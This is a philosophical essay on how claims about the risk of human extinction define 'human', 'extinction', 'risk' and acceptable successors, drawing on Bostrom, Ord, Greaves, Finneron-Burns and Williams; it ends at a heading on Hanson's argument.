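# Defining "risk", "survival", "extinction" and "human" in claims about risks to the human race

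## What a claim about risk to the human race leaves unsaid

"There is a 5% risk of human extinction this century" is a typical claim about risk to the human race. Philosophers, scientists and forecasters make such claims about nuclear war, climate change, engineered organisms and artificial intelligence. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the academic literature, includes all four threats. Most of these claims come from existential risk studies, a research field about 25 years old. Researchers in the field disagree about what "human", "extinction" and "risk" mean, and they often do not say which meaning they intend.

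A claim about the risk of extinction resembles a weather forecast but specifies little more than the century. A forecaster who gives a 5% chance of rain in Leeds tomorrow has specified the place, the day and, in the details of the forecast, how much water counts as rain. The claim about extinction leaves at least six things open.

- Who is human? EA Forum's *Human extinction*, an entry on a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, covers the members of the species *Homo sapiens* and nobody else. Other writers attach the word to capacities such as reason or moral judgement, which humans might lose and machines might gain.
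- Which successors count? The phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life", common in the field, would take in a clever species that evolved from some other animal long after people had gone. *Are existential risks just about humanity* proposes "humanity or its descendants" to keep such a species out.
- What ends them? A plague and a long collapse in births can both bring the population to zero. The New Atlantis' *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* adds a route on which, arguably, nobody dies: people turn themselves voluntarily into machines.
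- By when? Extinction at some date is inevitable, as Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out, if only because the universe will run down. The claim needs a deadline, and "this century" may mean by 2100 or within the next hundred years.
- What kind of probability? The philosopher John Leslie shows how much hangs on this. Leslie (1996), in *The end is nigh*, first put the risk of extinction within five centuries at about 5%, then raised it to 40% after looking at the dangers in the light of a statistical argument about our place in history.
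- Why does it matter? Some people mind the dying. Others mind the absence of everyone who would have lived afterwards. The answer may seem to have nothing to do with the 5%, but it does if the speaker defines the event by how bad it is.

### Four faults that go by the name of incoherence

Readers who notice these gaps tend to call the claims incoherent. "Incoherent" can mean ambiguous, equivocating, contradictory or vague, and each problem needs a different fix.

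A term is ambiguous when it has several meanings and the speaker has not chosen among them. Suppose Anna and Ben both sign a petition to prevent human extinction. Anna takes "human" to mean *Homo sapiens*. Ben follows the philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote in *The Precipice* (2020) that "humanity" should include any new kinds of moral agents that we give rise to (quoted in Finneron-Burns, *‘Humanity’*). If machines with a moral sense replaced every biological human, Anna would lose everything she signed for, but Ben might lose nothing. Ambiguity can also hide agreement. Eric Dietrich argued in *After The Humans Are Gone*, published in Philosophy Now, that the best thing we could do is build intelligent machines and then bring about our own extinction. He would refuse to sign the petition, yet Ben could accept the future he hopes for.

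Someone equivocates when they change the meaning of a word partway through an argument. In a crude example, someone argues that the extinction of humanity would end art and science, that humanity will be extinct if *Homo sapiens* evolves into a new species, and that evolution would therefore end art and science. Each premise is true on some reading of "humanity", but if the new species paints and does physics, no single reading makes both premises true.

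Published work contains subtler cases. The philosopher Johann Frick holds that humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake. He wanted to show that a reason to prolong humanity is not also a reason to have more people alive at any one time, and he argued that we can cherish and protect a thing without wanting more instances of it. Finneron-Burns replies that there is only one humanity, so the "instances" must be individual humans. But if cherishing humans does not commit us to creating any more of them, we may let humanity end, since every human dies. Frick told her that he did not intend this. Her own comparison suggests a way to fix the argument. Someone who wants to keep the Great Sphinx need not build another, but someone who wants to keep a forest has to go on planting trees, though not as many as possible. If Frick means throughout that humanity is like the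 forest, his conclusion survives, but he still needs to say how many people it takes to make up humanity.

Of these faults, only a contradiction makes a definition strictly incoherent, because nothing that happened could satisfy it. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* (Torres 2015) raised a possible contradiction in *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002), the paper that brought the term "existential risk" into academic use. In that paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted risks by scope and intensity and placed existential risks where the intensity is "terminal". He also counted among them some disasters that people survive, provided that these permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Calling a disaster with survivors "terminal" is odd but not contradictory, because he stipulated that the word covers both death and a permanent, drastic fall in the quality of life.

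Torres also found something closer to a real contradiction. Two definitions of "existential catastrophe" are in circulation, each with some support in Bostrom's paper, one about intelligent life that began on Earth and one about our species. Suppose the first human mind to run on a computer comes from a religious extremist, and its copies kill every human being, settle the cosmos and prosper. This is an existential catastrophe by the species definition, because our species is gone, but not by the broader one, because intelligent life from Earth is flourishing. Anyone who accepts both definitions has to say that an existential catastrophe both has and hasn't happened, and can avoid the contradiction by dropping one of them.

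Finneron-Burns describes a catastrophe that leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can barely stay alive and cannot rebuild the population. It is unclear whether humanity would be over, or how many survivors it would take for humanity to continue. She takes this lack of a clear answer as evidence that "human beings collectively" is not a very useful definition of humanity. That seems too quick, because a vague term can still be useful. Nobody can say exactly how many grains make a heap, but "heap" is still a useful word. And if "humanity" just means *Homo sapiens*, the answer is clear, since two people are alive and the species is therefore not extinct. Her example does show something about what we value, because many of us would find this outcome hardly better than extinction.

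### Whether an unqualified claim is meaningless

Émile P. Torres, who wrote the 2015 article on Bostrom's definitions, made the accusation most bluntly in 2025, saying that the statement "I oppose human extinction" is meaningless unless the speaker explains what they mean by "human extinction" and whether they object to the process of going extinct or to the state of being extinct. Torres is criticizing people who campaign against human extinction while looking forward to a digital species that would take our place.

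The complaint is fair against that target, but "meaningless" overstates it. The rival definitions overlap in many cases. If an asteroid killed all eight billion people next year and no successor existed anywhere, everyone in this debate would call it human extinction. Someone who says "I oppose human extinction" has told us that they oppose at least outcomes like this one, but the sentence is incomplete because listeners differ on what else it covers.

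A speaker can clearly warn of a risk to the human race without saying why the outcome would be bad, just as a parent can clearly oppose a school's closure without giving reasons. The reasons become important when somebody asks how much to give up to prevent the outcome. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, report the view of Karin Kuhlemann, a lawyer and philosopher, that an existential catastrophe would be bad because it would harm living people, not because the value of later generations would be lost. On her view, a disaster that kills everyone is not far worse than one that kills most people, and the slow, messy dangers that could cause the lesser disaster deserve far more attention than they get.

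*Not all extinctions are equal* argues that how humanity dies out matters to the definition of existential catastrophe. That is plausible because calling something a catastrophe already judges it to be bad. The argument does not carry over to "extinction", because a biologist can call the dodo extinct without judging whether its loss was bad.

### How the vocabulary arose

People wrote about the end of the human race long before they had technical terms for it. Beard and Torres trace the theme through Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man* (1826) to the 1955 manifesto in which Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other scientists warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. In 1983 the philosopher John Somerville founded a society against "nuclear omnicide". Such phrases probably needed little explanation, since writers and readers both took them to mean the death of everyone.

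Leslie's 1996 book *The End of the World* surveyed possible causes of extinction, from deadly diseases to high-energy physics experiments. He called the imminent extinction of humankind "Doom Soon", and the doomsday argument, which the cosmologist Brandon Carter originated, raised his estimate of its probability from 5% to 40%. The argument assumes that you are a random sample from all the humans who will ever live. Between 60 and 100 billion have lived so far. That puts you near the middle if the final total is 200 billion, which is unremarkable, but in the first thousandth if it is 100 trillion, which is surprising. On this argument, you should therefore shift some of your belief towards the smaller total, and hence towards an earlier end. Beard and Torres note that people outside the field are mostly sceptical of the argument.

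Even someone who accepts the argument has to decide whom to count. If the total excludes uploads (computer emulations of particular people's brains), Doom Soon could come true because everybody had uploaded.

Bostrom then widened the subject beyond extinction. In a notice about his paper, published as Foresight Institute's *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, he explained that "what I call 'existential risks'" are ways in which humankind could go extinct or have its potential permanently destroyed. He sorted the outcomes into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. In a crunch, human life continues but never develops into "posthumanity". Writers could now use the term without meaning extinction, but many did not adopt the wider meaning. In 2015 Torres found that authors more often used "existential risk" for human extinction, as did the website of the Centre for the Study of Existential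 Risk in Cambridge.

Beard and Torres date the start of the field to Bostrom's paper, with Leslie and the astronomer Martin Rees as forerunners, and divide its history up to 2020 into three waves. They add that the waves are not schools of thought and that many scholars have moved between them.

The first wave was transhumanist, meaning that its members wanted people to use technology to go beyond their biological limits. It was also total utilitarian, holding that more well-being is always better, even when it comes from adding people. The term "potential" made sense given those views. The second wave came with effective altruism, a movement that looks for ways to do the most good, and longtermism, which gives great weight to the far future. In 2015 two members of this wave, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Ord, defined existential risk in terms of the loss of expected value, which is the probability-weighted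 average value of the possible outcomes. Ord returned to potential in *The Precipice*, where extinction is one of three main types of existential catastrophe.

The third wave brought in people from disaster studies, environmental science and public policy, who study how failures in connected systems add up. They share no single ethical theory and define their terms more loosely. Some only name a scenario, such as the collapse of civilisation. Others use the term "global catastrophic risk". One published threshold for this is the death of about a tenth of the world's population, and another is "serious damage to human well-being on a global scale".

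Some critics think the older definitions were precise in the wrong way. In *Democratising Risk*, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp object that defining risk in terms of lost value ties the whole field to one group's values. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, complains that Bostrom set the threshold needlessly high, excluding planetary violence and mass suffering if humanity recovers.

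### Whether ordinary words are good enough

Asking for these definitions may reasonably seem pedantic. Finneron-Burns raises the objection herself. We talk about the survival of humanity, prosecute people for crimes against humanity and exclaim "oh the humanity" at a disaster, and we understand each other, so it seems we must already know what "humanity" means.

The three phrases use the word in at least two senses, and we can tell from context which is meant. Context helps much less with claims about distant futures. Nobody has met an upload or a posthuman, so we have no established habit of including them in "us" or leaving them out.

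The objection is still right in many cases. A government deciding whether to track asteroids needs no theory of successors, because an impact that killed everybody would be extinction on any definition. Much of the third wave's work on food supplies or disease control does not need one either. Precision is worth the trouble only when a decision or a number depends on it, as when a donor has to choose between refuges for biological humans and research into uploading.

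Anyone who compares estimates of risk needs to know which outcome each one describes. Leslie's first figure, a 5% risk of extinction over five centuries, comes to about 1% a century if spread evenly. Rees, in *Our Final Century* (2003), gave civilisation perhaps a 50% chance of surviving the next hundred years. The two estimates could both be right, because a civilisation can fall while the species lives on.

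### What a good definition has to do

A definition fit for these uses should settle how to classify the disputed cases, be checkable against the world, and make its value judgments explicit.

The plain species definition does well on the first two. Torres imagines that over millions of years natural selection turns us into a wiser, fitter and kinder species. By the species definition, that is human extinction. Many people will dislike this answer, but it is definite, and a biologist could in principle confirm it. The definition doesn't imply that the outcome is bad, so anyone who calls it a catastrophe is adding a value judgment and should say so.

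Definitions based on "potential" are more troublesome because people disagree about what potential is. A transhumanist measures it by technology and growth, while an anarcho-primitivist might hold that life will reach its full potential when people return to hunting and gathering. Torres argues that no fact could settle the dispute. "Permanent" is also hard to apply, because a civilisation might recover after a billion years in ruins, and nobody living in the ruins could know that it never would.

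Torres tentatively proposed defining the group at risk as the present population or any future population that we care about. This definition gives the result most readers would want for both the kindly descendants and the murderous uploads, and it makes the value judgment explicit. But it also makes claims harder to check, because two groups that care about different populations would apply the same definition and reach different conclusions.

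Greaves describes a partial remedy, which is to start from the evaluative idea and then replace or supplement it with a description of the cases that seem to matter most in practice. The description is easier to check, but the choice of cases still depends on values, and a reader with other values may find that the description leaves out what matters.

The three tests would turn the opening sentence into something like "I am 5% confident that by the end of 2100 no member of *Homo sapiens* will be alive, whatever may have replaced them, and I would regret this mainly for the sake of the people who died." A speaker who mainly regretted the loss of future generations could change the last clause and keep the 5%, but one who counted uploads as human would have to change the definition and recalculate the probability.

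## Deciding who counts as human

"Humanity" has four meanings in this debate, and a writer who uses "*Homo sapiens*" instead has picked one of them. Humanity can be all the living members of the species. It can also be a corporate entity that, like a university, continues as its members come and go. Other writers take it to be a set of capacities, such as reason, culture and moral agency, whatever kind of body has them. Finneron-Burns discusses these three meanings in a paper for the philosophy journal *The Monist* and defends a fourth, on which humanity is human bodies that also have reason, culture and flourishing lives.

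Whether an individual is human and whether humanity still exists are separate questions. Almost everyone would agree that a woman in a permanent coma is human. If everyone fell into a permanent coma, it would be much less clear that humanity had survived, though each person would be as human as before.

### Living members of the species

The easiest definition to apply is that humans are members of the species *Homo sapiens*, so humanity ends when the last of them dies. Finneron-Burns notes that scientists also use "human" more widely, for any member of the genus *Homo*, including *Homo erectus* and *Homo habilis*. She sets these other species aside because they died out long ago. Both usages include the same living people, but under the wider one, several human species have already gone extinct.

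Biologists have proposed more than twenty definitions of a species, and three kinds matter here. The best known, which Ernst Mayr put in its classic form in 1942, defines a species as a group of populations that breed with one another in nature, or could, and that do not breed with outsiders. This definition applies to populations, so a person who cannot have children is still human. It works badly across time, because nobody can find out whether a woman alive today could have had children with a man who lived 300,000 years ago.

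A lineage definition treats a species as a line of populations that evolves separately from other lines, and organisms belong to it by descent. Some biologists who define species this way hold that a lineage stays the same species until it splits or dies out, however much its members change. Torres imagined wiser, kinder descendants evolving from us over millions of years. By an interbreeding test, if anyone could run one, they might well count as a new species, and *Homo sapiens* would then be extinct. If the lineage never split, these biologists would still call them *Homo sapiens*. Defining "human" as *Homo sapiens* therefore settles whether such descendants are human only if the definition also specifies a species concept.

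A species defined by diagnostic traits is the smallest group of organisms that share both ancestry and a distinguishing combination of inherited features. This definition suits fossils because it doesn't require knowing which organisms could interbreed. Palaeontologists recognise *Homo sapiens* by a chin, a small face and a high, rounded braincase. Applied strictly, however, the definition may require naming a new species whenever an isolated population acquires a distinctive inherited trait that all its members share.

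All three kinds of definition put everyone alive today in one species, but they differ on whether to include the Neanderthals, who lived in Europe and western Asia until about 40,000 years ago. Neanderthals had long, low skulls, heavy brows and no real chin, so anatomists who define species by traits usually call them *Homo neanderthalensis*. But in 2010 geneticists published a draft of the Neanderthal genome and found that people with ancestry from outside Africa carry some Neanderthal DNA, about 2% on later estimates. This means the two groups had children together, and those children had descendants. Some scientists therefore prefer the name *Homo sapiens neanderthalensis*, which makes Neanderthals a variety of our own species. Others reply that species often interbreed a little at their edges, and that long stretches of our genome contain almost no Neanderthal DNA, a sign that natural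 selection worked against many of the mixed descendants. The same question arises for the Denisovans, whom scientists first identified from DNA in a Siberian cave. They interbred with both groups, and a bone fragment from the cave belonged to a girl with a Neanderthal mother and a Denisovan father.

Whether Neanderthals count as human doesn't affect a forecast for 2100 unless someone recreates one from DNA. But the difficulty of classifying them shows that the boundary of the human species is unclear in the past, and it may be just as unclear in the future.

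Biologists and philosophers also disagree about what sort of thing a species is. It might be a class, like gold, which includes any atom with 79 protons in its nucleus, wherever the atom came from. In the 1970s the biologist Michael Ghiselin and the philosopher David Hull argued that a species is instead an individual, a particular thing with a beginning and an end, and that organisms are its parts, much as cells are parts of a body. Suppose evolution on a distant planet produced creatures who matched us gene for gene. They would be human if *Homo sapiens* is a class, but not if it is an individual, because they would share no ancestors with us. Many philosophers of biology favour Ghiselin and Hull's view, partly because nobody has found a trait that all humans and only humans have.

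### Something that outlasts its members

If a species is an individual, it looks rather like a corporate entity, but philosophers who speak of humanity in the corporate sense usually require more than shared descent. Finneron-Burns finds the corporate idea in Ord's remark that cooperation let people form "something greater than ourselves", and in his talk of "our" future and "our" potential. She was forty when she wrote the paper and could expect to live about 43 more years, but she didn't expect to make great discoveries or perform at the Royal Opera House in that time. Ord's "our potential" still includes her. Whatever has this potential would be the same thing even if it consisted of different people.

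Frick imagines human generations that follow one another with no knowledge that any earlier generation existed, so each starts from scratch. He thinks the species survives in this case but much of what we mean by "humanity" does not.

The corporate answer fits the way people talk about the past. We say that humanity reached the Moon in 1969, although most people now alive had not been born. But nobody has said exactly what makes humanity the same entity over time. Frick cannot rely on descent alone, because his forgetful generations descend from one another in the ordinary way. If memory is also required, we need to know how much. Every people that lived before writing lost the names of nearly all its ancestors, yet nobody concludes that humanity repeatedly ended and began again.

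If humanity is thought of as separate from people, the interests of the two can also conflict. In Finneron-Burns's example, climate change threatens extinction, and people might have to give up so much to prevent it that they suffer for the sake of humanity's longer life. She is unsure whether any value that humanity has could outweigh that suffering. Someone who holds the species answer would instead describe the case as a conflict between people alive now and people who might live later. That description seems better because it makes clear who would gain from the sacrifice.

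### The Stupid Virus and Hell on Earth

Finneron-Burns rejects the species answer because in some cases the species survives but something important seems to have ended. One case is the pair of survivors who cannot rebuild the population. In another, which she calls the Stupid Virus, a virus spreads across the Earth and takes away people's ability to reason. They are still *Homo sapiens*, but they can no longer use complex language, make art and music, or do science. She suspects many people would say humanity had not survived, and infers that humanity must include some of our abilities and achievements as well as our bodies.

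Finneron-Burns connects the Stupid Virus case with a view that the philosopher Derek Parfit described in 1984. People who hold this view see little value in a mere sum of happiness and care most about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world. For them, extinction would be terrible because it would prevent the highest achievements, which still lie ahead. She argues that they have no reason to prefer the Stupid Virus to extinction, since those achievements would be lost either way.

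In the Hell on Earth scenario, everyone leads a wretched life, perhaps because of a climate catastrophe or a totalitarian world government. Finneron-Burns points out that if humanity is only the collection of people who happen to exist, extinction might be a mercy in this case. She suspects most people would again say that humanity had not survived.

Both cases depend on a distinction between what constitutes humanity and what gives it value. A thing's constitution is whatever it needs to be that thing, and its value may come from something else. Corked wine is still wine, although nobody wants to drink it, but wine that has turned to vinegar is no longer wine. Someone who recoils from Hell on Earth may think that humanity no longer exists in that scenario, or only that it has lost its value, and we cannot tell which from the reaction alone.

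Finneron-Burns finds Frick unclear about what counts as humanity surviving. He says that we have reason to want humanity to survive "in a flourishing state", but she cannot tell whether he thinks that humanity would end without flourishing or would only lose its value. She argues that on either reading he should accept extinction in the Hell on Earth scenario. To reject it, he would need a reason to keep creating unhappy human bodies if humanity has already ended, or a reason other than its value to preserve humanity if it has survived.

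### Capacities without the species

If reason and culture make up humanity, human bodies may be unnecessary. Bostrom drew this conclusion in 2013, when he defined humanity as intelligent life that began on Earth. He said that we have no reason to think the biological species concept matches what we have reason to value. Our species might change so much that its members could no longer breed with people like us, but he thought that this need not be a catastrophe and might be very desirable, depending on what we became.

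Ord would let "humanity" cover any new moral agents we create, because humans are the only beings we know of who can respond to moral arguments, examine the world and decide to do what is best. If we fail, he writes, the push towards what is best or just will vanish from the world.

Greaves warns against the "fetishization of species boundaries". She considers humans special because they have an unusually high capacity for well-being and the intelligence to develop technology, raise living standards and perhaps settle other planets. Another kind of being with both features would matter as much from an impartial point of view. She therefore reads "humanity" in definitions of existential catastrophe as short for "Earth-originating intelligent sentient life".

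Greaves does not require beings to belong to our species, but she does require them to be "Earth-originating", because she wants to measure what would be lost if life from Earth ended. Our descendants on other planets would count, since where a being lives has no moral importance in itself. An unrelated alien civilisation would not count, because it would exist anyway. The requirement does not imply that beings from Earth are worth more.

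These three philosophers have different capacities in mind. A highly intelligent machine without feelings would fit Bostrom's wording but not Greaves's. An intelligent, feeling creature that did not respond to moral argument would fit Greaves's wording but not Ord's. Anyone who defines "human" by capacities has to list them and say whether every member needs them or only some.

A more basic problem with using Bostrom's argument to decide who is human is that the argument is about what we should value. Someone could accept all of it and still use "human" for the species, just as someone can prefer a car to their horse without calling the car a horse. Finneron-Burns remarks that Bostrom and Ord do not seem to be concerned about humans or human extinction at all, only about what humans have or can do. They are free to care about that, but when they warn of "human extinction", many listeners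 will think they mean the death of everyone.

### Bodies, reason, culture and flourishing

Finneron-Burns expects many readers to object that they want human beings to do the thinking and flourishing. She replies that they need to explain why human bodies matter apart from what the people who have them can do. Readers would still need to explain this if the definition of "human" included bodies. She takes one explanation from the philosopher Bernard Williams's essay *The Human Prejudice* (2006). From the point of view of the cosmos, she says, it makes no difference which species reasons and makes art, but it may matter to us that our own does, because we feel kinship with our own kind.

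She concludes that we should define humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing. On this definition, humanity would end in the Stupid Virus and Hell on Earth scenarios. It would also end if machines replaced us, even if they could do everything that humans do. She also concludes that people who work on existential risk should try to preserve human beings together with their abilities and flourishing. The four answers compare as follows.

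| Case | Species | Corporate entity | Capacities | Bodies, reason, culture and flourishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can reason any more | Humanity survives | Unclear | Humanity has ended | Humanity has ended |
| Everyone can reason, but every life is wretched | Humanity survives | Humanity survives | Humanity survives, unless flourishing is on the list | Humanity has ended |
| Each generation starts from scratch | Humanity survives | Much of humanity is lost | Humanity survives | Unclear |
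| Machines with all our abilities replace us | Humanity has ended | Unclear | Humanity survives | Humanity has ended |

If the definition of humanity includes flourishing, then people who all live wretchedly are by definition not humanity. Finneron-Burns can fairly answer that they are still humans, since her definition applies to the whole group and not to each person, but the results are still awkward.

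If a world government made every life wretched for thirty years and then fell, and people recovered, Finneron-Burns's definition would imply that humanity ended under the tyranny and began again afterwards. Almost everyone would say instead that humanity had been through thirty terrible years. Someone living under the tyranny might also ask whether it would be better for humanity to end. Thoughtful people could disagree about that, but her definition implies that humanity has already ended. She would also need to say how much flourishing is enough. For most of history, roughly half of all children died before they grew up, and nobody thinks that humanity began when medicine improved.

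She could avoid the first two results by requiring only the capacity to flourish. People under the tyranny would have that capacity all along, much as a sleeping person still has the capacity to reason. But then humanity would count as surviving Hell on Earth, which she designed the definition partly to rule out.

It seems better to treat flourishing as part of what makes humanity valuable. We can then say that humanity survives in Hell on Earth but has lost most or all of what made its survival worth wanting. That captures the horror of the case and leaves open whether extinction would be worse.

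Reason is a more plausible part of the definition, because we can tell whether people are able to reason without first judging how good their lives are. But the species answer can deal with the Stupid Virus in the same way. The victims are human, their species is not extinct, and they have suffered a loss that many of us would consider nearly as bad as extinction.

### Williams's defence of a human point of view

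A well-known objection to including human bodies in the definition of humanity is that doing so may be speciesist. *Science and Speciesism* quotes the philosopher Peter Singer, who in 1975 defined speciesism as a bias in favour of the interests of one's own species and against those of other species. If that bias is like racism, a definition that requires human bodies may only express a prejudice.

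Williams denies that it is like racism. He starts from the claim that there is no cosmic point of view. Human beings are neither important nor unimportant to the universe, because there is no cosmic standard by which to judge them. But they are important to us, and our values are the only ones we have. Finneron-Burns's contrast between what matters to the cosmos and what matters to us therefore gives the cosmic point of view more weight than Williams would allow.

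Williams then looks at how people use "it's a human being" as a reason. Racists who have to justify themselves usually make some further, false claim, such as that the people they mistreat are less intelligent. We do not normally justify our concern for humans this way. If someone tells us there are human beings in a burning building, we send help without asking how intelligent they are. He admits that this difference does not prove our attitude is free of prejudice. Still, it gives critics more reason to say what they would use instead.

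Singer would decide who counts by checking each individual for the features of a person, such as self-awareness and rationality. Williams asks why those features matter and being human does not. If they matter because we value them, he argues, we value being human too. If they matter because the world is simply better for containing them, we are again relying on the cosmic point of view. He adds that some human beings, including infants and people with Alzheimer's disease, would fail the check.

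The essay ends with a story about aliens who are kind, reasonable and better than we are at running peaceful societies. They offer to rid us painlessly of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Some people would want to cooperate with them, and others would resist under a slogan such as "Defend humanity". Williams thinks the resisters would be appealing to loyalty to one's species, an ethical idea we already use whenever we give someone special consideration for being human. He does not think this loyalty permits cruelty to animals, since concern for them is also part of being humane.

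### Replies to Williams

In *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement* (2016), Jonathan Pugh, Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu change the fire example so that the people in the building are permanently unconscious. They think that we would then feel much less pressure to mobilise every resource, which suggests that we were responding to persons rather than to humans as such. They next imagine that we can save either a permanently unconscious human or a benevolent extraterrestrial with all the abilities of a person, but not both. They believe that we should save the extraterrestrial. They find it plausible that we may choose the human only when both are persons.

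These cases weaken the claim that being human counts for a great deal by itself, but they do not show that it counts for nothing. A fire brigade would probably still send a crew into a ward of patients in permanent comas. The philosopher Christopher Grau, who defends Williams in *A Sensible Speciesism?* (2016), borrows Cora Diamond's example that we do not eat our dead. The dead can no longer reason or feel, so our respect for them is hard to explain by the features of persons.

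Pugh and colleagues allow a limited role for loyalty to humanity. You may save your drowning brother before two strangers because you have a valuable relationship with him, but you may not choose someone because they are of your race. They suggest that shared history could make our tie to other humans more like the tie to a brother. Only other humans, they say, took part in the biological and cultural history in which we developed and used the abilities that set us apart from other animals. On this account, our reasons to favour other humans come from that history rather than from species membership itself. These reasons are weak, and they apply only after we have met our duties to all persons, human or not.

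The word "only" is harder to defend because Neanderthals shared much of that history with our ancestors and had children with some of them. Pugh and colleagues could say that humans are the only ones left who share it, which is true. But that history crossed from one population to another, so a boundary based on it may not match the boundary of the species.

In an earlier reply that Grau discusses, Savulescu calls species membership arbitrary, a matter of who can interbreed or what their chromosomes look like. Grau answers that Williams meant the everyday idea of a human being, which is much older than taxonomy, and not the biologists' concept. Savulescu imagines that half the people around us turn out to have silicon-based chemistry, and he expects that we would hardly care. Grau agrees and says we would still count them as human. Williams himself distinguishes human beings from living material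 that merely belongs to the species. He denies that a human embryo is already a human being, and recalls the philosopher Jonathan Glover's remark to an opponent of abortion that a man promised a chicken dinner would have a complaint if he got an omelette made of fertilised eggs.

Grau's answer clears Williams of the charge that he attached moral weight to chromosomes. But if silicon neighbours can be human, a biologist cannot settle who is human by examining them, and neither Grau nor Williams can rely on the precision of defining humans by species. A forecaster who needs a checkable definition should still say *Homo sapiens* and name a species concept if the choice of concept matters.

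Williams also attacks the ideal observer, an imaginary judge who takes in everyone's suffering equally and whom some utilitarians use to correct our biases. He thinks that anyone who really took in all that suffering would want to annihilate the planet. Grau reports Singer's reply that such an observer would take in all the happiness too, and responds that the suffering might still be more than any sane and decent person could bear. Singer's argument is stronger, because a feeling can be unbearable even if the world has more good in it than bad. Williams's main argument, that our reasons have to start from values we already have, doesn't depend on this point.

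That argument makes it defensible to care about human beings as such, but it does not establish Finneron-Burns's conclusion that a future with intelligent life but no humans would be no better than human extinction. Williams compares loyalty to the species with Basque separatists' loyalty to their people. A Basque patriot would mourn if there were no more Basques, and might fight to prevent it, without believing that a Spain full of other people would be no better than an empty one.

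## Deciding which offspring and successors count

Loyalty to a people usually extends to its descendants, including strange ones. A Basque patriot, for example, would not mourn merely because the Basques of 2300 differed from those of today. Loyalty to humanity probably extends to descendants too, so anyone who warns that the human race may end has to say which later beings would continue it.

### When one species turns into another

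If a lineage changes so much that biologists give its later members a new species name, the old species no longer exists, even though the lineage never died out. Biologists call this pseudoextinction. In a true extinction, the last members leave no descendants.

Palaeontologists meet this problem when they have a long run of fossils from one lineage, such as plankton shells in layers of seabed mud. The oldest and youngest shells may look like two species, but shells from neighbouring layers look alike, so someone has to choose where the first name stops and the second begins. Under the lineage definition of a species, the whole run would have one name, and nothing would have gone extinct, even in name.

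No generation would have to notice such a change, because every mother belongs to the same species as her children. Latin turned into Italian in much the same way. Parents and children always understood each other, but a modern Roman has to study Latin to read Cicero. A million years of human evolution would take about 40,000 generations, and each would have as much reason as we do to think of itself as human. A forecaster who counts pseudoextinction as human extinction therefore has no natural date to give for the event.

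Lineages also split. Suppose settlers on Mars have no children with people on Earth for so long that the two groups can no longer interbreed. Some biologists would say that *Homo sapiens* survives on Earth and has produced a new species on Mars. Others follow the entomologist Willi Hennig's convention that when a lineage splits, the original species ends and two new ones begin. By that rule, *Homo sapiens* would end even if the split killed nobody and people on Earth had not changed. Hennig's rule simplifies evolutionary trees, but it is a poor test of whether the human race has ended.

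Genetic engineering could produce either pattern. If parents edited a few genes in each generation, the change might be faster than natural evolution but just as hard to notice. If engineers gave some embryos an extra pair of chromosomes, those children might be unable to have children with unmodified people, and everyone would notice. The unmodified people would still exist, but if they later died out childless, *Homo sapiens* would be truly extinct while its close relatives flourished.

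Many philosophers think that turning into a new species would not be bad in itself. In *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, Sauchelli imagines that environmental damage gives all our descendants inherited traits that biologists rightly take as signs of a new species. These descendants speak some of our languages, appreciate most of our culture and improve on our technology. He suspects that at least some people in the debate would deny that we had gone extinct.

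His example is easy to accept because the descendants keep so many human traits. In Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Galápagos* (1985), the descendants of the last people on Earth evolve over a million years into furry, small-brained animals that swim after fish. Few readers would find much comfort in knowing that these animals are our descendants too.

### Five relations that might make a successor our offspring

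Genetic descent, the most familiar relation, includes Vonnegut's swimmers and excludes every machine. If parents edited their children's genes for enough generations, their descendants might carry none of our DNA. But you already have no DNA from most of your ancestors of fifteen generations ago, and they are still your ancestors. Descent therefore seems to depend on an unbroken chain of parents and children, whatever happens to the genes.

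Under a second proposal, anything we make counts as our offspring. That includes a sentient AI, meaning one with feelings and experiences, but it also includes a non-sentient AI and a toaster, and making either of those is not like having a child because neither is someone.

Successors might instead qualify by inheriting human culture or values. A researcher at a major AI company told Vox that it would be all right if no humans survived, because AIs learn from human text and so the human spirit would in some sense live on (*The people who actually want AI to replace humanity*, 2026). But a system can inherit our culture without our values, just as a historian can know all about Aztec religion without sharing its values. A non-sentient AI would also inherit as much text as a sentient one trained on the same books. And we are certainly the offspring of some of the people who lived 50,000 years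 ago, though we know almost nothing of their songs and beliefs.

Comparable moral status is a different kind of test, which a being passes if its interests matter as much as a person's. A sentient AI might pass, and a non-sentient one would fail on most views. Aliens with no connection to us would also pass, but nobody would call them our offspring. Moral status helps to decide whether a successor's life is worth caring about, but not whether the successor came from us.

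Lastly, existing people might accept a successor as their own, much as a family adopts a child who shares none of their genes. Torres's tentative definition of the group at risk similarly includes any future population that we care about. But a couple who adopt a child decide for one household, and nobody has the authority to adopt on behalf of eight billion people, who would disagree with one another anyway. Vox recounts that in 2015 Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, accused Elon Musk of speciesism because Musk did not want digital minds to take over. Wider opinion seems closer to Musk's view. In *Building an unpopular world*, Teslo (2026) discusses a survey of just over 2,000 Americans by the polling firm Blue Rose Research and concludes that Americans do not find Silicon Valley's visions of an AI utopia desirable. People could dislike such a future and still accept whoever lives in it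 as their successors, but the result should worry anyone who relies on acceptance.

The table applies the five relations to four possible successors. The last is an intelligent species that evolves from another animal after humans are gone.

| Relation | Gradually modified lineage | Sentient AI trained on human writing | Non-sentient AI | Species that evolves after us |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic descent | Yes, if a chain of parents is enough | No | No | No |
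| Made by humans | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Inherits human culture or values | Probably | Culture yes, values uncertain | Culture if trained on it, values doubtful | Only if it learns from what we left behind |
| Comparable moral status | Yes, if it keeps our capacities | Probably | No, on most views | Yes, if it is sentient and intelligent |
| Accepted by existing people | Probably | Disputed | Some would, most would not | Nobody knows |

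People disagree most about the sentient AI, because it has some of the relations but lacks one, descent through a chain of parents and children. Calling it our offspring is defensible if the speaker names the relation they mean. If they say only "our descendants", listeners may assume the AI descends from us through that chain.

### Hanson's argument that AIs are literally our descendants

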